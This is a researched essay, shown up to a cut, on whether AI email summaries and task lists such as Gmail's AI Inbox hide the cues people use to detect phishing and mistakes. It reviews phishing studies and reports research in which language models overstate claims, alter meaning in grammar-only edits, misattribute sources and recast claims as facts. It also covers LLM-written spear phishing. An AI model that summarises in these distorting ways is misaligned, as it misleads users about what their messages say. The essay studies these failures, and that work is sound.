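# Whether agent summaries remove the cues people use to notice that something is wrong

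## What happens when messages become a task list

An agent summary is a short text that an AI assistant writes in place of messages the user would otherwise read. The assistant is usually part of a mail or messaging program, and it runs on a large language model. Some agent summaries are a few sentences at the top of a long email thread. Others are task lists that turn each message into an action, such as "Pay invoice 4471". Google builds both kinds into Gmail, and Apple's software also summarises incoming messages, including scams.

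Someone who works from the task list and never opens the email doesn't see the sender's address, the wording, or when the message arrived. People use details like these to notice fraud and mistakes. Few experiments appear to have tested directly whether AI message summaries make people worse at noticing such problems, so much of the evidence has to come from related research on phishing (messages that impersonate someone trusted to obtain money, credentials or access), on how people work with automated aids, and on interface design.

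The idea of turning messages into a task list is older than the current models. *Task-Focused Summarization of Email* (Corston-Oliver, Ringger and colleagues, 2004) described SmartMail, a prototype that listed the action items in one email at a time and let the user choose which to add to a to-do list. Today's products work across the whole inbox, and their list can be the first thing the user sees in the morning.

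### An invented example

Sam pays suppliers' invoices. One supplier is Northgate, where Sam deals with Dana. (Sam, Dana and Northgate are all inventions.) At 23:40 on a Sunday Sam gets an email that shows Dana's name as the sender:

> Kindly pay invoice 4471 (8,400 euros) to our new account by noon on Monday. My phone is down. Dana

Dana did not write it. The address behind the name belongs to a lookalike domain: the part after the @ sign resembles Northgate's, but Sam has never had mail from it. Dana's own emails open with "Hi Sam". On Monday morning Sam looks at the assistant's task list and finds this line:

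> Pay Northgate invoice 4471 (8,400 euros) by noon Monday.

The number, the amount and the deadline all match the email. Someone who checked the line fact by fact would find nothing to correct, though they might ask why it doesn't mention the new account.

### From inbox to list

Any system that turns an inbox into a task list has to select messages, extract the requests in them, rewrite the requests as actions, merge duplicates, and rank what is left. A language model may do several of these in a single pass, so they may not be separate steps in an actual product.

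The assistant first filters out messages that don't belong on the list, because most email requires no action. It can apply fixed rules, such as skipping the spam folder, or use the model to identify important messages. Sam's email would probably pass, since it appears under a known contact's name and has a deadline.

Extraction means finding the request in a message and the details that belong to it, such as what to do, to what, and by when. In Sam's email, those are the payment, the invoice number, the amount and the deadline of noon on Monday. "To our new account" is a detail of how to pay, which an extractor could keep or drop. "My phone is down" isn't a request, so a system that looks for requests would probably drop it. But that sentence should worry Sam a good deal, because it discourages the phone call that would expose the fraud. A task extractor discards whatever isn't part of a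 task, which includes a lot of the evidence about a message.

Rewriting a message as a task also has a less visible effect, which is to remove the person asking. The email is a request from somebody who signs as Dana, but the list item is an instruction, "Pay", with no speaker for Sam to doubt. The item also includes the word "Northgate", which isn't in the body of the email. The assistant inferred it, either from Dana's name or from the look of the address, but the list presents it as a settled fact when it is what Sam most needs to question.

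Then the assistant merges messages about the same matter. Suppose the real Dana had sent invoice 4471 two weeks earlier. The assistant would combine her email and the fake one into a single item, and the genuine invoice would make the false instruction about where to send the money more credible. The assistant then ranks the items, usually by a mix of urgency and the sender's importance. A noon deadline set late on Sunday night, which a wary reader may take as a sign of pressure, would move the item to the top of the list.

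Organisations did this long before software could. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) called it uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. For example, a clerk reads forty stock reports and tells the manager that supplies will last until March. The manager can compare this with what else they know and decide how far to trust the clerk, but can't weigh the reports or see any doubts the clerk had. Much of an organisation's work would be impossible otherwise, because no manager can read everything, and the same defence holds for a task list. The manager can at least ask the clerk "are you sure?", and Sam can usually open the original email. But people may not do so, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of doing one's own checking.

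### Gmail's AI Inbox

Google announced AI Inbox for Gmail in January 2026. Gmail had more than 3 billion monthly users at the time, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces the future of Gmail with AI Inbox* (2026). Users open AI Inbox as a separate view from Gmail's menu. Google's help page *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* describes two sections. "Suggested to-dos" shows high-priority items from incoming email and explains in bold what the user needs to do, such as paying a utility bill by its due date. "Topics to catch up on" briefly summarizes updates that are often scattered across several threads, such as upcoming travel, restaurant reservations and purchase confirmations.

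AI Inbox uses only emails from Gmail's Primary tab, which excludes promotions and social updates. It leaves out spam and anything the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed, and it does not support attachments, encrypted emails or delegated inboxes (those that one person manages for another). Excluding spam protects people, since a fraudulent email that Gmail's filter catches should never become a to-do, but any fraud that does reach the list has already got past the filter. The lack of attachment support matters for somebody like Sam, because an invoice often arrives as a PDF attached to a two-line email, and the bank details to compare are in the PDF.

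Google's launch post, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, lists some of the signals used for ranking: people the user emails often, people in the contacts list, and relationships the software can infer from message content. The ranking is meant to move "high-stakes items", like a bill due tomorrow, to the top. Dana would do well on the first two signals. The post does not specify whether a stranger's address under Dana's name would do as well, and a buyer should ask any vendor about this.

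Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026) describes a reviewer's experience of using the feature for a few weeks. AI Inbox showed each task as a short bold summary with a longer description below it, and included all the source threads when a task drew on several. It picked out a warning about unauthorised parking from an email with the subject line "A new post has been added to the wall". The reviewer gets dozens of emails with that subject line and would have ignored this one. But when the reviewer and a partner received the same email, AI Inbox sometimes highlighted it for only one of them. This is one person's experience, but it is a reason not to treat an empty list as proof that nothing needs attention.

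Each to-do has a button such as View or Reply, and a link next to any item opens the related email, chat or other source. In Sam's case, a single click would bring back the address, the hour and the "Kindly". But the product gives people fewer and fewer reasons to click. Kim (2026) announced in May, in *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*, that AI Inbox would also draft replies, so that the user "can review and respond in seconds". Google says in *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search* that a sister feature, which answers questions typed into Gmail's search bar, "eliminates the need to review individual messages".

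Under the topics in AI Inbox, a "Mark all as read" button lets the user acknowledge the updates all at once. Google notes that this also marks the affected emails as read in the ordinary Gmail inbox. An unread email normally stays bold until somebody opens it, so the user has another chance to notice it. The button removes that cue, even though the user may have seen only a sentence about the email. An auditor who later finds the email marked as read therefore can't conclude that anybody read it. The read mark also affects the task list. Android Authority reported, early in the product's life, that AI Inbox treats reading, archiving or deleting an email as a signal that the user has already looked at the task.

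### Who has these summaries now

AI Inbox began with a small group of testers, moved on to Google's most expensive personal plan, and reached subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus and Pro plans in the United States in May 2026. In October it came to paying customers of Google Workspace, the version of Gmail and its sister programs for companies and schools. Google's announcement, which Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, gives 12 October as the start for organisations that take new features early and 26 October for the rest, with the Starter and Education editions to follow in the coming months. The feature works only in the US and in English. Personal accounts still need a paid AI subscription, as Mehta (2026), in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, noted at the time. (Sam, who pays in euros, probably couldn't have it yet. The list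 in the example comes from an imaginary assistant.)

According to the October announcement, "There is no admin control for this feature." Each user can untick "Show AI Inbox" in the settings, but a finance director who would rather the accounts department didn't work from it has no setting to turn off AI Inbox itself for the department.

Thread summaries, the short overviews at the top of long email conversations, have spread much further. On 10 November 2026, Google began extending them to all Workspace users aged 18 and older, on by default, over up to 15 days (Google, 2026). Administrators and users can both turn them off. The summaries also depend on a broader setting, "smart features", which is off by default in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan, according to Google's *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview*. People there get the summaries only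 if they or their organisation have turned the setting on. Elsewhere, users can remove the summaries by switching smart features off, but they also lose AI-assisted writing and proofreading, according to Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries*. Android Authority reports that free accounts are getting the summaries too, in eight languages.

A thread summary hides fewer cues than a task list because the messages are just below it on the same screen. A reader may stop at the summary, but the sender's name and the first lines of text remain in view. On phones, this difference is already shrinking. When an email sets the user a task with a deadline, Google can show the deadline, the task, a short summary and a "Remind me" button, in effect placing a to-do item above the email.

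### Cues, and how to count what people catch

A cue is any feature of a message that shifts a reader's belief about whether the message is genuine or correct. By this definition a company logo is a cue, even though anyone can copy one. How much a cue ought to shift the belief depends on how much more common it is in bad messages than in good ones:

odds after = odds before × (share of bad messages with the feature ÷ share of good messages with the feature)

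Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 1 in 200 emails asking Sam for a payment is a fraud. Half of the frauds mention a new bank account, compared with 1 in 100 genuine requests. A mention of a new account is therefore 50 times as common in frauds, and seeing one should raise Sam's estimate of the chance of fraud from 0.5% to about 20%. Suppose also that 80% of frauds come from a domain Sam has never seen, compared with 2% of genuine requests. That cue is 40 times as common in frauds, so seeing both would raise the estimate to about 91% if the cues were independent, which they won't quite be. The task list contains neither cue, so someone reasoning correctly from the list alone would keep the estimate near 0.5% and pay.

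Many of the cues in Sam's email concern provenance, meaning where a statement came from: the sender, the address, the channel, the time, and whether somebody quoted or forwarded it. Others are oddity cues, which stand out because they don't fit what the reader expects from this sender or situation. The sending time is part of the provenance, and it is also an oddity cue if Dana normally writes in office hours. "Kindly" is a common way to open an email, and it is odd here only because Sam knows that Dana writes "Hi Sam". To notice an oddity cue, a reader therefore has to remember how the sender usually behaves, and a person who has worked from task lists for a year may never have learned this. That last point is an inference, but it suggests that opening the original email might help a newcomer less than it helps Sam.

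Researchers need to measure two rates to find out whether summaries make people notice less. The hit rate is the share of bad messages that a reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good messages that the reader flags. If 10 of 100 emails are bad, a reader who flags 8 of the bad ones and 9 of the 90 good ones has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The hit rate isn't enough on its own, because someone who flags every email scores 100% on both. If a summary removes useful cues, the two rates should move closer together, because readers are less able to tell good messages from bad. If it only makes readers more or less suspicious, both rates should rise or fall together.

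## List the cues people use to spot a bad message

Researchers have studied how people spot phishing through interviews, eye tracking and simulated attacks on tens of thousands of employees. People give fairly consistent accounts of what made them suspicious, but it has been much harder to show that people who look at a particular cue catch more bad messages, and some careful studies found no effect. A designer deciding what a summary should keep needs both kinds of evidence. Almost all of this research concerns phishing rather than honest mistakes, such as a real supplier typing the wrong amount.

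### How suspicion forms

Rick Wash, who studies how people handle computer security, interviewed 21 IT experts for *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails* (2020) about times they had recognised a phishing email in their own inbox. The experts opened the email like any other and took it at face value, without inspecting it for signs of fraud. They tried to work out what they were supposed to do about it and how it related to the rest of their lives.

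While making sense of the email, the expert noticed what Wash calls discrepancies, little things that seemed off. None of these proved that the email was fraudulent, but as they piled up, the expert began to need another explanation for it. At some point one feature, usually a link with a request to act, made the expert think of phishing. The expert became suspicious only then and looked for technical details that could settle the question. Finally, the expert deleted or reported the email.

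So smaller oddities make readers uneasy before they check the technical details that phishing training emphasises. If people read summaries the same way, which is an inference, a summary that shows the sender's full address but removes everything odd would give readers no reason to check the address, even when it proves the message is bad.

Wash's experts could describe only the phishing emails they had noticed, so the interviews show how people can catch phishing, but not how often noticing several discrepancies leads to a catch or how often genuine emails contain similar discrepancies. In *How to trust your instincts to foil cyber attacks* (Piedmont Exedra, 2021), an article for general readers, Wash says that many real messages also feel a little off, for example when a boss has a bad day or a bank changes its policies. Wash argues that people notice oddities easily, and that the hard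 part is remembering that phishing exists. According to a longer extract on the Australian site IDM, almost everyone Wash interviewed without a security background had noticed several problems in a fake email and felt uncomfortable about it.

### What people without security training do

For *How Non-Experts Try to Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Nthala and Wash sent a fake phishing email to 31 non-IT staff at a large university. They interviewed the staff about it two or three days later, rather than having them choose their own examples. The email appeared to come from the university's IT services, announced a change to a technology the person used, and linked to a fake login page followed by a survey form. In each interview, the researchers and the participant drew a timeline of what the participant had noticed and done.

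The participants dealt with email in four stages. They worked out the context (which part of their life the email belonged to, and whether it mattered), read the email, acted on it, and then looked for a sense of closure, for instance by marking it as done. They could become suspicious in any of the first three stages, and the cues that made them suspicious differed by stage.

Alice (the names are pseudonyms) became suspicious before she opened the email, because when she sorted her inbox by sender, it didn't group with earlier messages from the IT department. Bob became suspicious while reading, because the email described archiving old files in a way that didn't match his organisation's practice. Dave became suspicious while filling in the form, because it asked for his date of birth and address, which earlier university forms had never done. He then checked the sender's address and saw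 the wrong domain. Despite her suspicion, Alice clicked the link and completed the survey because she had recently clashed with her boss about an email she hadn't acted on.

Most participants looked only at the sender's name. If the name fitted the context, they rarely checked the address until something else had made them suspicious. Some consulted colleagues instead. Bob asked whether others in the office had received the same email and concluded from their answers that it was phishing.

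With a task list, the user skips the first two stages and starts at the third, doing what the email asks. Alice and Bob each noticed something odd before that stage. Dave would have had the same chance of noticing a problem as before, because the oddity he noticed was in the form.

The researchers' logs recorded 16 participants trying to log in on the fake page, but only 6 people remembered the page in these interviews. The next study relies on much older memories, so its findings call for some caution. Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021), in *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, surveyed 297 people in the United States without technical expertise. Each recalled one suspicious email and answered detailed questions about it.

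The email was unexpected in 95% of cases, and 86% of respondents said it seemed different from their usual email. Asked what had stood out, 76% chose the request for an action, 52% the topic, 44% links, 41% mistakes or poor quality, and 38% the sender's name. The most common way of investigating was to look more closely at the sender's address, which 36% did. Another 18% asked somebody else for an opinion, 12% looked more closely at a link, and 6% tried to phone the supposed sender.

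One respondent received a demand for payment that seemed to come from a business customer and knew at once that it was fake because "we don't pay them". The respondent could tell from knowing who owes money to whom, without needing a typo or a strange link.

But these percentages describe only bad messages that people remember, and 78% of respondents had decided that theirs was not safe. The survey has no matching figures for genuine email, so it can't show how strongly any of these cues suggests that a message is bad. Most work email asks for something, so a request is probably weak evidence of fraud, however many people notice it. It becomes useful when the reader asks whether this sender would make this request. Suspicion can also be wrong. One respondent grew wary of a fraud alert, phoned the company on a familiar number, and learned that the email was genuine but badly put together.

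People also notice what is missing. In the survey, 15% said the body of the email lacked something important and 14% said it held less information than they would expect, while only 7% found too much information. People reading a summary can hardly use this cue, because every summary leaves things out and they can't tell whether the sender or the assistant omitted a detail.

Wash and colleagues argue that only the user knows whether an email was expected. They made this argument before assistants could read a whole mailbox. An assistant could now check whether an invoice follows an order in the same inbox, but it would still have no record of an in-person conversation.

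### Whether looking at a cue helps

Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, gave 115 university students and staff a simulated Gmail inbox and asked them to handle the email for a club event, without mentioning phishing. Four of the 20 or 30 emails in the inbox were phishing emails that the researchers had drafted with language models and adjusted by hand. Participants fell for about 2.7 of the four on average, and only one fell for none.

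In eye-tracking data from 78 participants, those who looked at the sender's details in more of the phishing emails fell for fewer of them (a correlation of −0.36). Looking at a link's real address, which nearly everyone saw only after clicking, made no detectable difference. The kind of request seemed to matter a good deal. 30% of participants fell for an email that asked for credit card details, while 82% fell for one that asked for a university login, though the two emails also differed in other ways.

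The correlation doesn't show that looking at the sender protects anyone. If people check the address because they are already suspicious, as Nthala and Wash found, then whatever made them suspicious may explain both why they checked and why they weren't fooled.

The 87 participants in *Forest or trees?* (Conway, Yu and colleagues, 2025) all knew that they were looking for phishing. The researchers blurred each email, so participants had to click on an element, such as the sender's address, logo or greeting, to see it clearly. They correctly classified 81% of the phishing emails and 80% of the genuine ones. Those who checked the sender's address caught no more phishing than those who didn't, and no other viewing pattern predicted success at catching it. Conway and colleagues suspect that people judge an email as a whole. But the emails were impersonal and came from other people's inboxes,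 so participants had no history with the senders and couldn't use the kind of oddity that Alice noticed.

Half of the participants also had to remember a pattern of four coloured squares while they decided. After adjustment for other factors, they caught about 7 percentage points less of the phishing email than the other participants did, and correctly accepted about 9 points more of the genuine email. Distraction seems to have made people more trusting without making them much worse at telling the two kinds of email apart.

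The evidence on tone is less clear. Respondents to the survey by Wash and colleagues reported little fear, worry or similar emotion, with no average above 2.2 out of 5. But in a scenario study of 41 people, *I didn’t know I would be this excited not to be scammed*, Weidhaas, von Preuschen and Distler (2026) found that negative emotions led participants to stop and detect the phishing. Phishing training often teaches people to look for urgency, but in one experiment urgent wording made no significant difference to how suspicious people were of phishing emails, although it did affect their suspicion of legitimate ones. The experiment's abstract appears among the related work in the US National Science Foundation's record of *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*.

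### The NIST Phish Scale

A company that sends its staff simulated phishing emails learns little from a 10% click rate unless it knows how hard the email was to spot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to rate that difficulty. It combines a count of cues with a score for how well the email's pretext fits the recipient's work, which NIST calls premise alignment.

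Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, list 23 cues of five types:

- errors, such as spelling mistakes
- technical indicators, such as a lookalike domain
- visual presentation, such as an imitation logo
- language and content, such as a generic greeting or a sense of urgency
- common tactics, such as posing as a colleague

The rater counts every instance, so three spelling mistakes and two grammar mistakes add five to the total. In slides from NIST, 1 to 8 cues count as few, 9 to 14 as some, and 15 or more as many. An email with more cues should be easier to catch.

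For premise alignment, raters score elements of the scenario on a five-point scale, as the government news site Route Fifty (2020) explains. These elements include mimicking a common workplace process and referring to current events. A better fit should make the email harder to catch. The two scores then combine into a rating of difficulty:

| Number of cues | Weak fit | Medium fit | Strong fit |
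|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many | Easy | Medium | Medium |

Dawkins and Jacobs's scale counts features that tempt people to click as cues, along with features that alert them. One of the listed cues is "Mimics a work or business process", and one example given is a notice of invoice. Imitating an invoice therefore adds a cue, which should make the message easier to catch, but it probably also increases premise alignment, which should make the message harder to catch.

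Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested the scale at a US financial technology company, where 12,511 employees each received one simulated phishing email. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the emails rated easy, 8.7% of those rated medium and 15.0% of those rated hard. The ratings predicted behaviour, but they accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked, partly because so few people did.

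The study is good evidence that emails vary in difficulty, but the scores that Rozema and Davis give for the individual emails don't support the idea that people clicked less because they had more cues to notice. The easy emails had 13 to 17 cues and the hard ones had slightly more, at 14 to 18. The hard emails also didn't fit the employees' work better on average. One of them had 18 cues and the lowest score for fit, a combination rated as easy in the NIST table. Perhaps the security staff who did the rating recognised something that made certain emails harder to spot, or a few very tempting emails happened to land in the hard group.

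The experiment also tested training employees to recognise phishing. Trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and untrained ones 9.8%, a difference well within chance. Being taught the cues apparently didn't get people to use them on an ordinary working day.

Even so, the people who do notice can protect those who don't. Rozema and Davis compared the time of the first report with the time of the first click for each email in each training group. In 36% to 55% of cases, depending on the group, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked on it. If a company gives everyone summaries, it could lose some of these early warnings, and some employees could miss bad messages they would otherwise have spotted.

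### Twenty-six cues at Walmart

Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested cues more directly in *Phish Out of Water*. Working with Walmart's information security research team, they examined 26 cues of five types in a simulated phishing campaign that reached more than 50,000 employees, of whom 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey, completed by nearly 3,000 people, suggest that clicking did not differ between the cue types.

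At least three quarters of the employees neither clicked nor reported. Some of them presumably recognised the email as phishing and deleted it, while others may never have opened it. The share who noticed could therefore be well above 17%, but the campaign's data don't show how far.

The survey result weakens the claim that some types of cue protect people much better than others. If a false address protected people far better than a spelling mistake, employees whose emails contained a false address should have clicked less. A designer can't cite this study as a reason to keep the address and drop the wording, or to do the opposite.

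The researchers compared types of cue with each other, so their results don't show that cues are useless. Testing whether cues protect people at all would require comparing emails that contain them with emails that don't. The survey could also have missed moderate differences. If the 3,000 respondents were spread evenly over the five types and clicked about as often as everybody else, each type would have 600 people and roughly 43 clicks, and a real difference between 7% and 9% could easily go undetected. People who answer a survey about phishing may also differ from those who ignore it.

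The Walmart result fits Conway and colleagues' suspicion that people judge a message as a whole. Any type of cue would then add to the same general unease, so all types would work about equally well. But the result would look the same if hardly anybody noticed any of the cues. A summary that strips out every cue at once could do serious harm if readers judge the whole message, even though losing any single cue does little. It would do less harm if hardly anybody notices cues. Interviews suggest that people do notice cues, but the interviews were with small groups or with people recalling their successes.

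### When the attacker writes well

Language models can now write fluent, personal phishing emails, which makes clumsy wording a less useful cue. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with 101 people. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, compared with 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient. Emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself also reached 54%. Much stronger models have since replaced those it tested.

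A far larger field experiment followed in 2026, with 7,741 participants. *AI Goes Phishing*, a release from BIFOLD, a German research institute involved in the study, describes generic and personalised phishing emails, each written either by a person or by AI. Personalised AI emails got 2.4 times as many clicks as generic phishing (the release's subtitle rounds this up to three) and cost about 3 cents each. Attacks written by people still had the highest success rates. The researchers used only simple models that run on local machines, and the participants had received security training and knew they were in a study, so click rates in ordinary life could well be higher.

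This experiment varied personalisation, so it doesn't directly test what happens when spelling mistakes disappear. But it shows that an attacker can cheaply replace impersonal wording, which recipients might otherwise recognise. Personalised emails may also fit the recipient's work better, so readers can lose a warning sign and gain a false reason to trust the email. Rozema and Davis question whether the Phish Scale will stay relevant, since it relies on flaws that AI-written phishing may not have.

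Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 40% of frauds used to contain clumsy wording, compared with 4% of genuine emails. Clumsy wording would then have multiplied the odds of fraud by 10. If AI reduces the 40% to 6% and the 4% stays the same, clumsy wording multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Good writing used to be mildly reassuring because frauds were more often clumsy, but people who still find it reassuring are mistaken.

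Genuine senders also use AI. If an assistant drafts a colleague's replies, the colleague's real emails may stop sounding like them, and a reader who relies on personal style will raise more false alarms. This is an inference, but it suggests familiar phrasing will become a less useful cue even without an attacker.

Provenance should be a more reliable cue, because an attacker who writes well still doesn't have access to the real sender's address. It fails when the attacker has taken over a genuine account, or when people read only the sender's name, as most of the university staff did.

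### A working table of cues

A cue audit compares messages with their summaries and records which cues the summaries kept, weakened, lost or invented. The table below groups the cues an auditor can start from. It separates evidence that people use a cue from evidence that using it helps them catch phishing. The ratings are judgements based on the studies above.

| Cue | What to look for in the message | Evidence that people use it | Evidence that it helps |
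|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Sender's name and address, channel, time, quoting or forwarding | Strong for the name and moderate for the address, which 36% checked in the survey by Wash and colleagues. Little on channel or time. | Mixed. Zhuo and colleagues found that people who looked at the sender fell for less phishing. Conway and colleagues found no such link. |
| Tone | Urgency, threats, clumsy or impersonal wording | Moderate for mistakes, which stood out to 41% in the same survey. Weak for urgency. | Weak. Weidhaas and colleagues link negative emotions to detection, but in only 41 people. AI removes many of the wording cues. |
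| Oddity | Departures from the sender's habits, unusual procedures, missing details | Strong in interviews, both with the experts in Wash and with the staff in Nthala and Wash. | Indirect. It comes mainly from people's own accounts, and no experiment here isolated it. |
| Request | Payment, login details, personal information, a link to click | Strong. It stood out to 76% in the survey, more than any other feature. | Moderate for requests about money, which made Zhuo and colleagues' participants more wary. Weak for login requests. |
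| Context | Whether the reader expected the message, whether it fits current work, whether colleagues received it | Strong in people's own accounts. The message was unexpected in 95% of the survey's cases. | Uncertain. A good fit can also deceive, as the success of personalised phishing in BIFOLD's release suggests. |

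## Check which cues survive the summary

A table of cues lists what an auditor should look for in messages, but it doesn't show how many of those cues reach someone who reads only the summary. Even without an attacker, a summary can lose a cue in at least five ways. The assistant may never receive or show a detail such as the sender's address. It may correct odd wording, drop details that seem unimportant, or blend several messages together. It may also restate a claim as a fact or a request as an instruction. Senders can also alter summaries on purpose, which is a separate problem.

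Researchers have measured something like each of these, but mostly in science papers, news, essays, videos and product reviews rather than email. A science paper is long, public and carefully hedged, while the email to Sam is 19 words, and much of what is wrong with it depends on what Sam knows about Dana. The studies show what language models tend to do when they rewrite text, but their percentages shouldn't serve as estimates for an inbox.

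### Details the assistant never receives or shows

Some cues never reach the model. A mail program stores the sender's address, the time and the attachments separately from the body of the email, and a developer decides which of them to pass to the model. A model that receives only the subject and the body can't mention that the sender's address uses a lookalike domain. Even if the model receives the address, the summary may leave it out.

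Nobody appears to have published measurements of this for mail products. The nearest evidence concerns research agents, AI systems that search the web and write reports with citations. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports that GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from search extracts, typically about 585 characters long, so any caveat further down the page never reached it.

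The researchers then gave both models the full text of the cited pages, told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or did both. Together, the two changes cut the share of claims that materially overstated the evidence from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone did much less. If the same holds for email, giving the model the sender's address won't help much unless the developer also tells it what to do with an unfamiliar address.

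A buyer can test for this kind of loss in a few minutes by sending the same email from a known address and from a lookalike. If the two summaries are identical, the reader can't tell the emails apart, whether or not the model received the address.

### Odd wording that gets corrected

A model that shortens a message usually rewrites it in its own words, which are fluent and fairly formal. This removes cues such as the word "kindly", spelling mistakes, and any trace of how the sender normally writes.

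Models do this even when the user asks for much less. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes how three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars, sometimes with instructions to correct only the grammar. The models still changed the meaning, and they often removed colloquial phrases and anecdotes. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for the cars. In a grammar-only edit, Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps" and changed the first part to the more formal "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the comparison.

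Summaries by models from different companies also resemble each other in style. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found this when comparing summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with summaries written by people. The models used a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences than people did. Human raters found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent than the human ones, but less informative and less faithful to the source. In a summarized inbox, fraudulent messages would gain that coherence as well as genuine ones.

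Summaries can also change the tone, and not always towards calm. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compares product reviews and news interviews with their summaries and records whether the framing changed, for instance from negative to neutral. It changed in 14.5% to 16% of cases for most models, and in 34.5% for the small model Phi-3-mini. In the interviews, shifts from neutral to negative were roughly as common as the reverse. All of these models are now old, but if current ones behave similarly, a summary could make a threatening email sound routine or a routine one sound worrying.

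Losing the greeting in a summary probably matters more than losing clumsy wording. Attackers can now write well with AI, but a fraudster who has never seen Dana's emails still doesn't know that they open with "Hi Sam".

### Details that seem unimportant

Every summary leaves things out, and which details are important depends on the reader's question. The phrase "to our new account" in an email hardly matters to someone asking what to do on Monday, but it matters a lot to someone asking whether the email is genuine.

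The closest test of the harm this does is *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026). The researchers asked a language model to judge whether 74 long Japanese medical videos were real or fake. One of the researchers had labelled 64 of them fake and 10 real. The model always saw the title and description, along with either the full transcript or one of three shortened versions: a summary by another model, passages picked out by a retrieval system, or selected health-related sentences in their original wording.

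| What the model read | Fake videos caught (of 64) | Real videos wrongly called fake (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 63 | 6 |
| Selected sentences | 55 | 4 |
| Retrieved passages | 50 | 3 |
| Summary | 32 | 2 |

The model missed one fake video when given the full transcript and half of them when given the summary. The summaries contained fewer informal hedges, such as "maybe" and "I wonder", and fewer words about emotions, time and other people. Institutional and technical terms took up a larger share of the text. Wake and colleagues suggest that these changes made the fake videos look more coherent and authoritative than the original speech.

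The last column shows that the false-alarm rate also fell, from 60% to 20%, as the hit rate fell from 98% to 50%. At least part of the change therefore came from the model becoming less suspicious in general, and ten real videos are too few to show how much worse it became at telling real from fake. The summaries came from Qwen2, a small model well behind current ones. The judge was also a language model, and people's ability to spot fakes might fall by more or less than the model's did.

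The selected sentences did better than the summary, perhaps because they kept the speakers' own words. But when the researchers checked eight of the videos by hand, the selection had kept only 23% of the relevant sentences. It tended to miss points that speakers made indirectly, through metaphors or personal stories. It could easily miss a remark like "My phone is down" in the same way.

### Several sources merged into one

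An assistant that combines messages has to interpret them together. Singha Roy and colleagues call a conclusion "smoothing" if it is stronger or broader than its sources jointly support. In one of their examples, a report described three techniques that could each cut computing costs in particular settings and stated that using them together "ensures" fast performance, although the cited sources had not tested the combination.

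To measure smoothing, the researchers extracted the main claims from reports by seven systems and collected evidence for and against each claim from the documents the report cited. A language model scored every claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and the researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. On four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of claims by the two GPT 5.6 systems scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

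These figures are rough, because in a check on 73 claims, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more. The study also doesn't show that merging causes the problem, since each system's reports were no more smoothed when they cited more documents. The systems may write conclusions that are too strong regardless of how many sources they have.

Readers of merged text can also lose track of who said what. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 news answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, such as missing sources or claims that the cited source didn't support. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the other three. One Gemini answer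 treated a satirical Radio France segment as serious evidence and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

The assistants produced those answers in May and June 2025 and may well have improved since. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with any significant problem had already fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The broadcasters wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from DW, one of the participants. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures, which suggests that no newer round had come out.

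Linking to sources is easier for a mail assistant than for a news assistant, because the program can track which emails the assistant used and link to them automatically, as Gmail's AI Inbox does. But a correct link doesn't show which part of a merged item came from which email. If the assistant combines Dana's real invoice with the fake one, Sam can't see that the invoice number came from both emails and the deadline only from the fake.

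Merging could also help. The strongest sign of fraud in Sam's case is that the two emails give different bank accounts, and an assistant that reads both is well placed to point out the conflict. If the assistant instead resolves the conflict without mentioning it, the summary loses that cue.

### Claims that become facts

A summary can repeat a claim correctly and still drop the signs that it was only a claim. Suppose a supplier writes to Sam, "I think we may have been paid twice, could you check?" An agent could put this on a task list as "Recover duplicate payment", and Sam, reading only the list, would not know that the supplier was unsure.

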